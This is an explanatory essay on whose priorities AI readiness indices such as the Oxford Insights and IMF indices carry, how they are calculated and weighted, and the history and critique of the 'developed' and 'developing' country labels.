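# Whose priorities AI readiness indices carry, and how communities can define success for themselves

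## What is an AI readiness index, and what would it mean for one to embed a power's priorities?

An AI readiness index scores countries on how well prepared they are to use, build or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, published the first index of governments in 2017. Universities, a news company and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) followed. In September 2026, WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology industry associations, launched another, which scores 105 economies. *Are we ready for AI?*, by the economist Levy Yeyati (2025), describes governments and development institutions using these scores to set budgets, design national strategies and manage reputations.

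All of them are composite indices, which combine many separate measurements, called indicators, into a single score. Broadband quality is one indicator, and the existence of a national AI strategy is another. Publishers group related indicators under headings called pillars, score each pillar, and then combine the pillar scores. The United Nations has used this method since 1990 for the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

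The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, written for Oxford Insights by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. Kenya came 68th. That rank does not show that Kenya scored 70.74 out of 100 on Resilience, the pillar for managing the risks that AI brings to society, and 39.17 on AI Infrastructure, which covers computing power, networks and data.

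"AI readiness" has no agreed meaning. Iida and colleagues define an AI-ready government as one that can harness AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions of the same index covered only whether a government could use AI in public services. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how smoothly a whole economy could adopt AI and, by design, leaves out who leads in inventing it. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University, avoids the word "readiness" and measures "AI vibrancy", the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. Levy Yeyati proposes keeping "readiness" for the capacity to adopt AI and "preparedness" for the capacity to adapt to its consequences, for instance by retraining workers who lose their jobs. A country with fast networks and a weak safety net would do well on readiness but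 badly on preparedness. According to Levy Yeyati, most indices blend the two.

| Index and edition | Publisher | Home country | Countries | Question the publisher sets out to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights | United Kingdom | 195 | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
| AI Preparedness Index 2023 | IMF | International body, based in the United States | 174 (nine later lost their scores for lack of data) | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? |
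| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | United States | 36 | How much AI activity, development and impact does a country have? |
| Global AI Index 2024 | Tortoise Media | United Kingdom | 83 | Who leads in AI investment, innovation and implementation? |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Researchers in Beijing led by Yi Zeng | China | 40 | How well does a country govern AI, given its level of AI development? |
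| Global Index on Responsible AI 2024 | Global Center on AI Governance | South Africa | 138 | How far do governments protect human rights and support responsible AI? |
| Latin American AI Index (ILIA) 2024 | CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, with the UN's regional economic commission | Chile | 19 | How advanced is AI in each country of the region? |

The country counts for the last two rows come from Puerta Pereira's survey *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, which sorts the field into indices of development and adoption, indices of governance and responsibility, and a few that attempt both. Coverage can change quickly. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) followed a first edition that assessed only 14 countries a year earlier.

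A country's rank depends a good deal on what the index measures. India stood 72nd on the IMF's index when IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, reported the scores in June 2024. It is 27th in the 2025 Oxford index. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025) reports that it came third in Stanford's 2025 release. Some of that spread comes from the different years and from Stanford's much shorter list of countries. But a large country with many engineers and patchy internet access is also likely to score well on total AI activity and poorly on connections per hundred people, and both scores can be accurate.

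### Control, content and effect

Critics say that the indices embed the priorities of global powers. These are states that can shape the rules and institutions others work under, chiefly the United States, China and the larger European states acting through the EU. *Data Critique*, a student project at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the 2024 Oxford index, briefly argues that a score drawn from whatever is easy to count reflects the priorities of developed countries and marginalizes countries with incomplete data.

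Saying that an index "embeds" a power's priorities can mean at least three things. The control claim is that powerful states decide how the index is designed. The content claim is that its criteria give high marks for what those states already have, or want others to have. The effect claim is that the index moves other countries towards those states' model. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two, and each needs different evidence.

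Evidence of control would include a grant with conditions attached, an official who picks or vetoes indicators, or a draft that changed after a government complained. Evidence against it would be that funders had no say over the criteria, or that the publisher had overruled them. The public record on the Oxford index offers little evidence either way. At first the index covered only members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. Oxford Insights' *2019 Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) extended it to all UN countries with support from the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body. That shows a rich state's money paying for wider coverage, but not Canada choosing an indicator. The six advisers to the 2025 edition include one to Bangladesh's AI programme, a researcher at the African Centre for Technology Studies and a World Bank manager. This is mild evidence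 against control by any one power, though the list doesn't show whose advice was followed. The "home country" column in the table is even weaker evidence about control, because Stanford is a private university and Tortoise a private company, and an American or British address doesn't make either an arm of the state.

The content claim is easier to check, since anyone can read a list of indicators. The IMF's index gives a country higher marks for low tariffs, for letting capital move freely in and out, and for leaving wages to individual firms instead of central bargaining. The IMF argues that low tariffs help a country get foreign AI technology and that flexible pay lets firms compete for skilled people. It acknowledges that central bargaining can promote retraining and protect workers' rights, but still gives countries lower marks for it.

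These criteria reflect at least a contestable economic doctrine, and one that Washington promoted for decades. But the United States raised its own tariffs steeply in 2025, and several EU members still bargain over wages for whole industries at a time, so the criteria fit a school of economics better than they fit what any one power now does. For the content claim to succeed, a critic has to name the power and the priority, and show that a different route to the same end earns a lower score. Showing that ranks shift when the suspect indicators are removed would strengthen the case. The best evidence against the claim would be that the indicator predicts what the index is supposed to measure. For tariffs, that would mean that among countries of similar income, those with low tariffs adopt AI faster.

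Every index contains values, so their presence alone doesn't show that an index embeds a power's priorities. Iida and colleagues call their own framework "normative" because it covers what governments should think about, but they try to leave open how each government acts on it. Some publishers go further and name the standard they measure against. The OECD (2026) presents its new OECD.AI Index as a way to track progress in implementing the OECD's own Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that its members adopted in 2019. The criteria are therefore meant to match those members' preferences. This is a fair way to check whether governments that signed up to the principles are keeping their promise, but it would be much harder to justify as a general measure of how advanced a country is.

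The effect claim needs evidence that being measured or ranked changed what governments did from what they would have done otherwise, which is called reactivity. Good evidence would be a law or budget that followed a poor score, matched the items scored, and came with documents citing the score as a reason, while similar countries outside the index made no such change. If those countries made the same change at the same time, the claim would be much weaker.

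Much of the apparent evidence falls short of this. Kazakhstan's ministry for AI publicised the country's rise of 16 places to 60th in the Oxford index, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. (Oxford Insights later corrected its scores, and Kazakhstan is now 58th.) The publicity shows only that the ministry welcomed the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is more suggestive. It reports that over half of new national AI strategies came from developing countries that had never had one before. Having a strategy earns points in several indices, so reactivity could explain the pattern, but so could ministers noticing that AI had become important. Levy Yeyati's 2025 paper treats it as established that political distortions lead countries to "invest for the index". The version that the Inter-American Development Bank published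 the following March, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), has a more cautious abstract, in which flaws in the indices "might" create that incentive.

Readiness scores could plausibly influence policy. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, the economist Pierre Mandon looks for countries whose IMF scores are higher than the sophistication of their economies would predict. He finds 24, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. Mandon reports that the group stands out most on the regulation and ethics pillar, and he advises other governments to create an AI governance body and adopt privacy rules in line with international standards. A ministry that took the advice would be moving towards rules that other states had a large part in writing, and it might also be protecting its citizens better. The effect claim would be true whether or not citizens were better protected,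 which is a reason not to treat the claim by itself as an accusation.

One of the three claims can also be true when another is false. In the 2024 version of Stanford's tool, both indicators in the Education pillar count AI degree programmes taught in English, so an excellent programme in Korean or Portuguese adds nothing. The United Kingdom leads that pillar. This content is slanted, but no state had to control the tool to make it so; lists of English-language programmes are probably just easier to find. Control is also possible without slanted content. A foreign ministry could pay for an index and appoint its authors, yet end up with criteria that the lowest-ranked countries would have chosen themselves. The effect could occur without either control or slanted content. If a university with no state funding published flawless criteria and the United States came first, a minister elsewhere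 might copy American law because of that ranking. Mandon warns against this sort of copying, since Singapore's approach to regulation, for example, depends on decades of trust between government and industry.

An index can embed a power's priorities without anyone intending it, so a publisher's good faith doesn't show that its index is free of them. A funder may hire the experts it already knows, and authors may use the data that exists. Readers may also use an index in ways its publisher advised against. The IMF tells users to treat its index as a rough guide to areas for improvement and not to rank countries with it, but the IndiaAI report led with India's rank.

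### Unfair measurement and an unequal world

A low score can mean that the index is unfair to a country, or that the world has been. The 2024 Oxford index, for example, included supercomputers as an indicator. If the aim is to measure who can train a large AI model at home, a country with no supercomputers should score lower than one with several, and its low score reflects a real inequality. But that edition was about using AI in public services. If the country's clinics get good results from small models on rented servers, marking it down for owning no supercomputer is an error, because the indicator doesn't measure how well those clinics use AI. The same country may lack computing power that it badly needs and still have clinics that the index underrates.

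The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Better indicators would fix the error about the clinics but would not provide any computers. In the 2025 Oxford index, North America (two countries, in this case) averages 81.51 and Sub-Saharan Africa 29.12. Some of that 52-point gap is surely real, since Iida and colleagues point to basic shortages of electricity and digital infrastructure in the African region. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the choice of indicators. Levy Yeyati argues that this choice accounts for a good part of the gap in Latin America, because the indices count patents and formal strategies and overlook informal businesses and services that people reach by mobile phone. To confirm that, someone would need to measure separately how much AI people in the region actually use and compare the results with the scores.

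Measurement error can also work against powerful countries. China, one of the two strongest AI powers in the world, comes eighth in the Oxford index, and its Public Sector Adoption score of 49.02 is below Kenya's 62.14. Iida and colleagues think China's overall rank probably understates its abilities, because its government discloses little and its technology runs largely apart from Western platforms and standards. A defender of the index can take this as a sign that the errors reflect gaps in the data rather than the interests of powerful countries. A critic can answer that an index that misses what happens outside Western platforms is a Western measure. That reply has some force, but it narrows the charge from "global powers" to particular ones, and it would need support from the indicators.

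## Who decides which countries count as developed or developing?

No single body decides. The World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations (UN) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) classify countries in different ways, and their results often conflict. In 2024 the World Bank classified Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, as an upper-middle-income economy, while the UN classified it as a least developed country. The IMF classifies South Korea as an advanced economy, but the country keeps some rights as a developing country under older WTO agreements. Some AI indices use the World Bank's groups to fill gaps in their data. The labels are about seventy years older than the indices, so there is a much longer record of who set the standard and how governments responded to it.

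### From "underdeveloped areas" to "developing countries"

US President Harry Truman announced four aims for American foreign policy in *Truman's Second Inaugural Address* (1949). The fourth, which became the Point Four programme, was to share American science and industrial technique with "underdeveloped areas". He called economic life there "primitive and stagnant" and the poverty of these areas a threat both to them and to richer places. He did not say how to tell which areas were underdeveloped.

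The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Point Four* (1949), a background report written at the Library of Congress, gave no rule either. It located the lowest living standards in most of Latin America, the Middle East, the Far East and Oceania. From the start, the policy combined American self-interest with a plan to reduce hunger and disease. The report was frank that the United States hoped poorer countries would buy more American machinery, produce minerals that were running short, and become readier to support American policies. It also expected these societies to change their customs, and thought that success would depend partly on people's saving habits and willingness to work. But it ruled out "dollar imperialism" and forcing American ways on anyone, and said Washington would act only on request.

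The habit of ranking nations predates Truman. In *Outlook for the 'Developing country' category*, Farias traces it to the phrase "civilized nations," used by European philosophers and jurists and still found in the statute of the International Court of Justice. "Developing" later replaced "underdeveloped" because it implied that a country was progressing.

For a while the two groups were far apart. Farias compares the 20 largest economies of 1975. In those usually called developed, life expectancy averaged 73 years and women had about two children each. In nearly all the others, people died 10 to 20 years sooner and women had two to three times as many children. Then oil made several Gulf states richer per person than Western Europe, while Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised. After that, dividing the world into two groups became less and less accurate.

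### The rules in use today

| System | Who decides | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank income groups | Bank staff, using methods agreed with the Bank's board | National income per person, compared with three thresholds | Aid and tariff preferences, where other bodies use the groups; a surcharge on some Bank loans |
| IMF "advanced economies" | IMF staff | No strict criteria | No loans or votes |
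| UN least developed countries | A UN expert committee, then UN member states; a country must agree to join | Income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks | Trade preferences, aid and technical help |
| UN statistical regions | UN statisticians | Geography and convention | Nothing directly |
| WTO developing-country status | Each member, for itself | Self-declaration, which other members can challenge | Lighter obligations and longer deadlines in trade agreements |

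Each July the World Bank sorts 218 economies by gross national income (GNI) per person, without a vote by their governments. GNI per person is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad, divided by the population and converted into US dollars at an exchange rate averaged over three years. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the thresholds that apply until June 2027. A country is low-income at $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that. According to *The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income* (Fantom and Serajuddin, 2016), Bank economists assemble the estimates, mostly from national statistics, and managers in the Bank's data group approve each year's thresholds.

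Two of the World Bank's income thresholds come from old lending rules. The low-income threshold began as the cutoff for the "civil works preference", which favoured local builders in the poorest countries when they bid for construction contracts. *Why $12,616?* (Center for Global Development, 2013), by a former director of the Bank's research department, traces this cutoff to $200 per person in 1971. The next threshold up once determined which countries could take 17 years to repay a loan, on terms the Bank no longer offers.

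In 1989 World Bank staff set the high-income line at $6,000 per person in 1987 prices, a figure that was never based on a lending rule. The Bank's *How are the income group thresholds updated?* acknowledges that this line put every country that earlier lists had called "industrial", which meant members of the OECD, into the top group. Since then the Bank has adjusted the thresholds only for price changes in a few large economies. Fantom and Serajuddin report that by 2014 average world income had reached $10,779 per person, not far below that year's high-income line of $12,735.

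The Bank also once said that the thresholds reflected a "stable relationship" between income and measures of well-being such as infant mortality. The former research director searched for documentation of that relationship and found none.

Although the cut-offs are arbitrary, the income scale they divide reflects real differences between countries. Fantom and Serajuddin compared countries' ranks on income with their ranks on other measures. The correlation was 0.80 with the share of births attended by skilled staff and −0.88 with the share of people living on less than $2 a day (1 or −1 would be a perfect match). A country near the bottom of the income scale almost certainly has more poverty than one near the top.

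Near a threshold, though, a statistical revision can move a country into another group without changing anyone's income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes Togo's exit from the low-income group chiefly to a census that cut its estimated population by 11.7%. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Namibia moved down in 2025. According to the World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025), UN demographers had raised its population estimate by 13.8%, which lowered its measured income per person.

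Moving into a new income group can still cost a government money. Since the 2019 fiscal year, the World Bank has charged extra on loans to countries that stay above the high-income line for more than two years in a row, although its help page describes the groups as having no consequences for its own operations. Outside bodies attach more consequences to the groups than the Bank does. The OECD's aid committee uses them to decide which countries can receive official aid, and the US Trade Act provides for the President to remove high-income countries from a tariff-preference scheme. Eligibility for the Bank's cheapest loans depends on other rules as well as income. In the 2016 fiscal year, 47 of the 77 eligible countries were middle-income.

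The World Bank (2016) stopped separating "developing" from "developed" countries in its main statistical series. Its staff had argued that the division was losing relevance and that the UN's new development goals set targets for the whole world. But the Bank continued to apply common standards to countries. It kept the four income groups and their thresholds, and it ranked countries' business rules in its *Doing Business* reports until 2020.

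The IMF still divides the world into "advanced economies" and "emerging and developing economies". It says this division "is not based on strict criteria, economic or otherwise". In the past it has cited income, export diversity and links to global finance. In practice, joining the euro seems to be enough: the IMF reclassified Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Croatia as advanced economies when they adopted the currency. A country gains no loans or votes from the change, because the IMF keeps a separate list for its cheap lending. Nielsen (2011), in the IMF working paper *Classifications of Countries Based on Their Level of Development*, examines the systems of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme and finds the reasoning behind all three unclear.

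The UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs) has the most explicit rules. An expert body, the Committee for Development Policy, reviews the list every three years against three criteria:

- **Income.** At the 2024 review, the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category* put the limit for joining at $1,088 per person and the level for leaving at $1,306.
- **Human assets.** This index covers child and maternal mortality, literacy and schooling. A country qualifies to join at 60 or below and to leave at 66 or above.
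- **Economic and environmental vulnerability.** This index covers exposure to shocks such as natural disasters and unstable exports. A country qualifies to join at 36 or above and to leave at 32 or below.

According to UNCTAD's *The Least Developed Countries Report 2023* (2023), a country joins the least developed countries (LDC) category only if it meets all three criteria in one review and consents. To leave, it normally has to pass two of the three thresholds for leaving at two reviews in a row. The UN Committee for Development Policy recommends each change, and UN member states act on it through the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly. UN DESA's *The LDC category after the 2024 triennial review* (2024) counts 45 members, 33 of them in Africa. The committee (2024) found that Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met the conditions for leaving for the first time, while Timor-Leste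 and Zambia no longer did.

Least developed countries (LDCs) can sell many goods to richer countries duty-free, pay reduced contributions to the UN, and have extra time before they must enforce WTO patent rules. But the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) reports that many LDCs have been unable to use some of the measures meant for them.

An older label also affects which countries can be on the list, because the UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) applies its criteria only to countries in "developing regions". UN statisticians had long treated Europe, Northern America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as developed and nearly everywhere else as developing, with no income test. That division put Moldova in a developed region and Singapore in a developing one. The statisticians removed both categories from their standard list of regions in December 2021, but the committee was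 still using "developing regions" in 2023.

### Self-declaration at the WTO

At the WTO, a country becomes "developing" by declaring that it is, and about two-thirds of members have done so. For "least developed" status, the WTO follows the UN list. Developing status gives a country access to special and differential treatment, more than 150 provisions that allow, for example, more time to cut tariffs or higher limits on farm subsidies. It doesn't entitle the country to the extra tariff cuts that rich countries offer to poorer exporters. Each importing country chooses who receives those, so the states with the largest markets keep a good deal of control.

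The United States has pressed other WTO members to give up developing-country status. In March 2019, Brazil agreed to forgo special treatment in future WTO negotiations in return for US support for its bid to join the OECD. That July, the Trump administration issued a memorandum that singled out China and also named much richer economies, including Singapore and Qatar. The administration said that unless the WTO made substantial progress on reform within 90 days, the United States would stop treating countries as developing if it judged their claims unjustified. In October, South Korea announced that it would not seek special treatment in future negotiations.

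China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the rights it already has. Chinese officials presented the decision as a voluntary contribution to the trading system, but it came after years of American demands and during a tariff dispute, so pressure probably played some part. China gave up fairly little, because it had accepted stricter terms than most developing members when it joined in 2001, and the WTO concludes few new agreements. Brazil's case is much better evidence of a powerful country changing another's trade status, since the exchange was explicit.

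### The postdevelopment argument

The most thorough attack on these labels comes from postdevelopment theory, a school of thought that formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Two of its central texts are the essay "Development" by the Mexican writer Gustavo Esteva, published in *The Development Dictionary* (1992), and *Encountering Development* (1995) by the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar. Their argument has three premises:

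1. To call people underdeveloped is to define them by what they lack. Esteva dates the change to the day of Truman's speech, when some two billion people with very different ways of life became a single category.
2. A lack implies a standard, and here the standard is the rich industrial countries. Everyone else appears to be at an earlier point on the same road.
3. A shortfall invites someone to correct it. Escobar argues that development institutions turned poverty into a technical problem, which gave foreign experts and lenders a standing reason to plan other people's lives.

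Escobar concludes that the label helps keep powerful states in charge, even when everyone involved means well. He therefore calls for alternatives to development, with local movements deciding what should change, rather than just better development projects.

Truman's speech fits the first premise well, and so do the LDC criteria, which measure early deaths, illiteracy and vulnerability. But poorer states sought the LDC category themselves. In the 1967 Charter of Algiers, the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, asked for special measures for its least developed members. The General Assembly approved the first list in 1971. Governments can also refuse the label, as Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe each did after meeting the criteria.

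In 1967 the poorest states asked for a category of their own because they saw that the benefits for developing countries were going mainly to stronger ones. A postdevelopment theorist could answer that their governments had already learned to see their countries through Western eyes, and that may be true of some of them. But if accepting the label is taken as evidence of its power, and refusing it as resistance to that power, then nothing a government does could count against the theory. It seems fairer to take the request at face value.

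The history of the World Bank's thresholds supports the second premise. In 1989 Bank staff set a line that put the "industrial" countries above it. The Bank later said its thresholds reflected a link between income and well-being, but its former research director could find no documentation of that link. Measuring progress by GNI also favours some ways of living over others, since GNI leaves out unpaid household care and, as Fantom and Serajuddin acknowledge, counts subsistence farming and informal work only roughly in poor countries. On the other hand, the high-income line is now less than a fifth of American income per person, and the countries above it include Uruguay and Saudi Arabia, whose societies are very different. Governments have also adopted the scale for their own purposes, as Ghana and Bangladesh did when they made middle-income status a national target. The classification holds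 countries to a common standard of market income, but they can meet it without becoming like the United States.

The first evidence for the third premise is the division of votes at the World Bank and the IMF. The United States has about 16% of the votes at each. Changing either institution's founding articles takes 85%, so the United States is the only country that can block a change alone. The countries that most need to borrow have small shares. A board with this balance of power agreed on the methods behind the income groups. This is evidence of influence over the rules, but not that any government has moved an income threshold to suit itself. Once the rules are set, staff apply them to every country.

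Lending programmes can also do things nobody asked for. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), the anthropologist James Ferguson studied a project in Lesotho whose planners misunderstood why people there kept livestock. The project failed to change how people kept their animals, but it built a road that tied the district more closely to the capital. Ferguson's case shows that experts can make serious mistakes when they treat a place as a technical problem. It doesn't show that the label "developing" gave them their power, because a poor government has little room to refuse a lender whatever anyone calls the country.

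The WTO record is harder to fit with the third premise. At the WTO, "developing" status frees a government from obligations that powerful states would like it to accept, and the United States has spent years trying to take the label away from its rivals. It would have little reason to do that if the label mainly served American dominance. Farias argues that "developing" is becoming less useful for analysis but remains useful in diplomacy, especially for the larger emerging countries, which use it to claim benefits and to present themselves as part of a group with shared interests. This suggests a narrower version of the premise, in which powerful states try to control who holds the label but weaker states can use it against them.

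### Does postdevelopment theory romanticise poverty?

Critics have often charged that postdevelopment writing romanticizes traditional life. The political economist Ray Kiely made the charge in the title of a 1999 paper, *The Last Refuge of the Noble Savage?* One story that postdevelopment writers tell shows what he had in mind. The activist Helena Norberg-Hodge recalled asking a young man in Ladakh, in the Indian Himalayas, to point out the poorest houses in his village. He answered proudly that there weren't any. Years later she heard him telling a tourist how poor his people were. Postdevelopment writers believe outsiders had taught him to see a decent life as deficient.

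The story is good evidence that comparison can damage people's view of their own lives, but it gives little information about how many children in the village survived infancy. Parents didn't need Truman to tell them that a child's death was a loss, and many people in poor countries have demanded clinics and schools without prompting from Washington. The anthropologist Marc Edelman similarly argues that much development grew out of poorer countries' own demands.

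Postdevelopment writers reply that they never opposed change. The Iranian writer Majid Rahnema accepted that most people living hard lives want change, but objected to others designing it for them. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the critics with a weak case against measurement in general. If people want lower child mortality, an index of child mortality measures something that matters to them, even if a foreign committee compiles it. The critics still have a strong case against standards that the people concerned would not choose.

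Kiely also objects that postdevelopment writers, like free-market economists who want the state to do less, distrust central planning and prefer local initiative. A village association cannot build a national power grid or bargain with a foreign mining company, so a movement that gives up on the state may leave local people with less control than they had. The political scientist John Rapley adds that someone who holds that all truth is constructed and arbitrary is claiming at least one truth that isn't. Escobar can avoid this contradiction by claiming only that particular institutions built particular categories, which the Bank's records from 1989 support.

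### Other names

The terms "Global South" and "Majority World" are attempts to avoid implying that other countries are behind rich ones. "Global South" usually refers to countries with a shared history of colonisation and a weak position in world institutions. It is only loosely geographic, since it excludes Australia and often includes Mongolia. It also covers countries as different as China and Tuvalu, the same problem that made "developing" less useful. "Majority World", which the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam promoted from the 1990s, refers to the fact that most people live in these countries. Of all the names, it best answers the complaint about defining people by what they lack.

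Neither term has an agreed membership rule or confers any rights, which is partly why activists and diplomats can use them freely. A trade ministry deciding which countries' exports to exempt from tariffs would still need a list, and someone would have to choose the countries on it.

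## How is an AI readiness index calculated?

The publisher of an AI readiness index has many more decisions to make than the World Bank staff who had to divide a single scale into four income groups. The publisher decides what question the index should answer, picks indicators, puts them on a common scale, estimates missing figures, sets how much each item counts and averages the results. The arithmetic is simple, but most of these steps allow more than one defensible choice, and the choice can change how countries rank.

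### The question and the indicators

For the 2025 index, Oxford Insights widened its question from AI in public services to public benefit in general. Iida and colleagues give three reasons: public services are only one way for AI to benefit people, governments also have to deal with the harm AI can do, and the governments that use the index want broader advice.

Because the question changed, the criteria did too. The old index had three pillars (Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure). The new one has six, divided into 14 separately scored dimensions and 69 indicators, up from 40 indicators in the 2024 edition.

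The criteria changed between 2024 and 2025, which makes the two years' rankings hard to compare. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Spain from 31st to 13th. Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to growing evidence of what it can do. They may be right, but China's rank would probably have changed under the new criteria anyway. To separate a country's progress from the effect of the new method, someone would have to rescore the 2024 data under the 2025 criteria.

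Mistakes can also change a country's rank. Oxford Insights published the 2025 index in December and replaced it in January 2026 because some scores and ranks were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December results, with the Philippines 49th, China sixth and South Korea eighth. The corrected version ranks the Philippines 43rd, China eighth and South Korea fifth.

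### From phone subscriptions to a final score

The 2023 edition is good for following a single indicator because Oxford Insights published detailed rules for all 39. One was the number of mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people, which came from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

Suppose a country has 104 subscriptions per 100 people. That number can't be averaged with a yes-or-no answer about data protection law until both are on the same scale. Oxford Insights used min-max normalisation, which places each value between a minimum and a maximum:

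score = 100 × (country's value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For phones, the minimum was 0 subscriptions per 100 people. The maximum was 130, because Oxford Insights judged that subscriptions beyond that made no significant difference. The country therefore scores 100 × 104 ÷ 130, or 80.

That 80 was the score for one of five indicators in the Data Availability dimension, which was one of three dimensions in its pillar. The index had three pillars. Oxford Insights took a simple average at each level, so the phone score added 80 ÷ 5 ÷ 3 ÷ 3, or about 1.8 points, to the country's final score.

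When an indicator had no natural ceiling, Oxford Insights set the maximum at the highest value any country had reached. A country can therefore improve and still lose points if the leader improves faster.

On some indicators, a few countries are also far ahead of everyone else. If the leader has 160 supercomputers and another country has four, plain min-max normalisation gives the second country 2.5 out of 100. For supercomputers and seven other lopsided indicators, Oxford Insights replaced each value x with the logarithm of 1 + x before normalising, which shrinks large differences. The country with four machines then scores about 32. Choosing between these methods is a matter of judgment, and using the logarithm treats a country's first few supercomputers as more important than its hundredth.

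Oxford Insights described all indicators in that edition as equally weighted, but the weights were equal only within each dimension. An indicator's share of the final score depended on how many others were in its dimension. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, which was one of four in one of three pillars, so it was worth 100 ÷ 3 ÷ 4, or 8.3 points. Having a national framework for AI ethics shared a dimension with four other indicators and was worth 1.7 points. A government could therefore gain five times as many points for publishing a strategy as for publishing an ethics framework, though Oxford Insights probably did not decide that strategies were five times as important.

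### How much each pillar counts

In the 2025 edition the pillars no longer have equal weight. The formula for the final score is a weighted sum:

final score = (weight 1 × pillar score 1) + (weight 2 × pillar score 2) + … + (weight 6 × pillar score 6)

The January report does not state the weights, but it gives every country's pillar scores and the final scores of several countries, which is enough to work them out. One set of weights reproduces, to within 0.01, the final scores of ten countries in the report, from the United States (88.36) to Peru (56.52). It also matches the scores for India, Türkiye and Kazakhstan in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. With thirteen matches and only six weights to find, coincidence is very unlikely. Here are the weights, applied to Kenya:

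| Pillar | Weight | Kenya's score | Points towards Kenya's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 69.00 | 6.9 |
| Governance | 15% | 70.63 | 10.6 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 39.17 | 9.8 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 62.14 | 9.3 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 35.48 | 8.9 |
| Resilience | 10% | 70.74 | 7.1 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **52.6** |

The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar together make up half of the final score. The second covers skills, the AI industry and the spread of AI through the economy. These are Kenya's two weakest pillars. Weighting all pillars equally would raise Kenya's total to 57.9, but most other countries would gain too, so Kenya would climb only from 68th to 65th.

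Other countries would move further with equal weights. Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th, China would drop from 8th to 12th, and Switzerland from 26th to 38th. Switzerland scores only 39 on Policy Capacity, which would count for about 17% of the total instead of 10%.

The weights also determine how much a gain on one pillar offsets a loss on another. With AI Infrastructure weighted at 25% and Policy Capacity at 10%, one extra point on AI Infrastructure makes up for losing two and a half points on Policy Capacity. Anyone who adds the two pillars together has to choose a trade-off between them, though few people would defend this exact one.

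A pillar's effect on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. If every country had the same score on a pillar, that pillar would have no effect at any weight. Policy Capacity scores range from 0 to 100, with Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom at the top. AI Infrastructure scores range from 16.63 in Burundi to 91.77 in the United States. After weighting, Policy Capacity can separate two countries by up to 10 points and AI Infrastructure by up to 18.8. The largest possible gap from AI Infrastructure is therefore less than twice that from Policy Capacity, although its weight is two and a half times as large.

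Small differences in score can also look large as ranks. Applying the weights to the published pillar scores gives the Netherlands, in fourth place, 77.18 and China, in eighth, 76.27, so five countries are within one point of each other. The January correction raised China's final score from 75.55 but lowered its rank.

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index has a simpler design than the Oxford index, though Puerta Pereira classes both as measures of demand for AI rather than supply. The IMF scores countries from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted pillars: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Regulation and ethics therefore makes up a quarter of the IMF score, while Governance, the closest Oxford pillar, makes up 15% of the Oxford score. Equal weighting is still a choice, one that gives trade and innovation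 policy together as much influence as all of a country's digital infrastructure.

The OECD built its 2026 index from 28 AI-specific indicators, grouped under the five policy areas in its own Recommendation. The index covers only OECD members. The IMF, by contrast, scores countries on general economic conditions such as tariffs, which affect AI only indirectly.

### How a third pillar can reverse a ranking

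A country's score can depend heavily on what the publisher includes in the index, as an invented example shows. Country A has a detailed AI policy and plenty of computing power, but few of its AI services work in the languages most people speak at home. Country B has a less detailed policy and less computing power, but its AI services in local languages are good.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
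| Policy | 80 | 60 |
| Computing | 70 | 50 |
| Services in local languages | 30 | 75 |
| Average of the first two pillars | 75 | 55 |
| Average of all three | 60 | 61.7 |
| Geometric average of all three | 55.2 | 60.8 |

Country A leads by 20 points if the index covers only policy and computing, but country B leads by 1.7 points if it also includes local-language services. Neither country has changed, and no single score is wrong. A government that saw only the first ranking would conclude that B should copy A.

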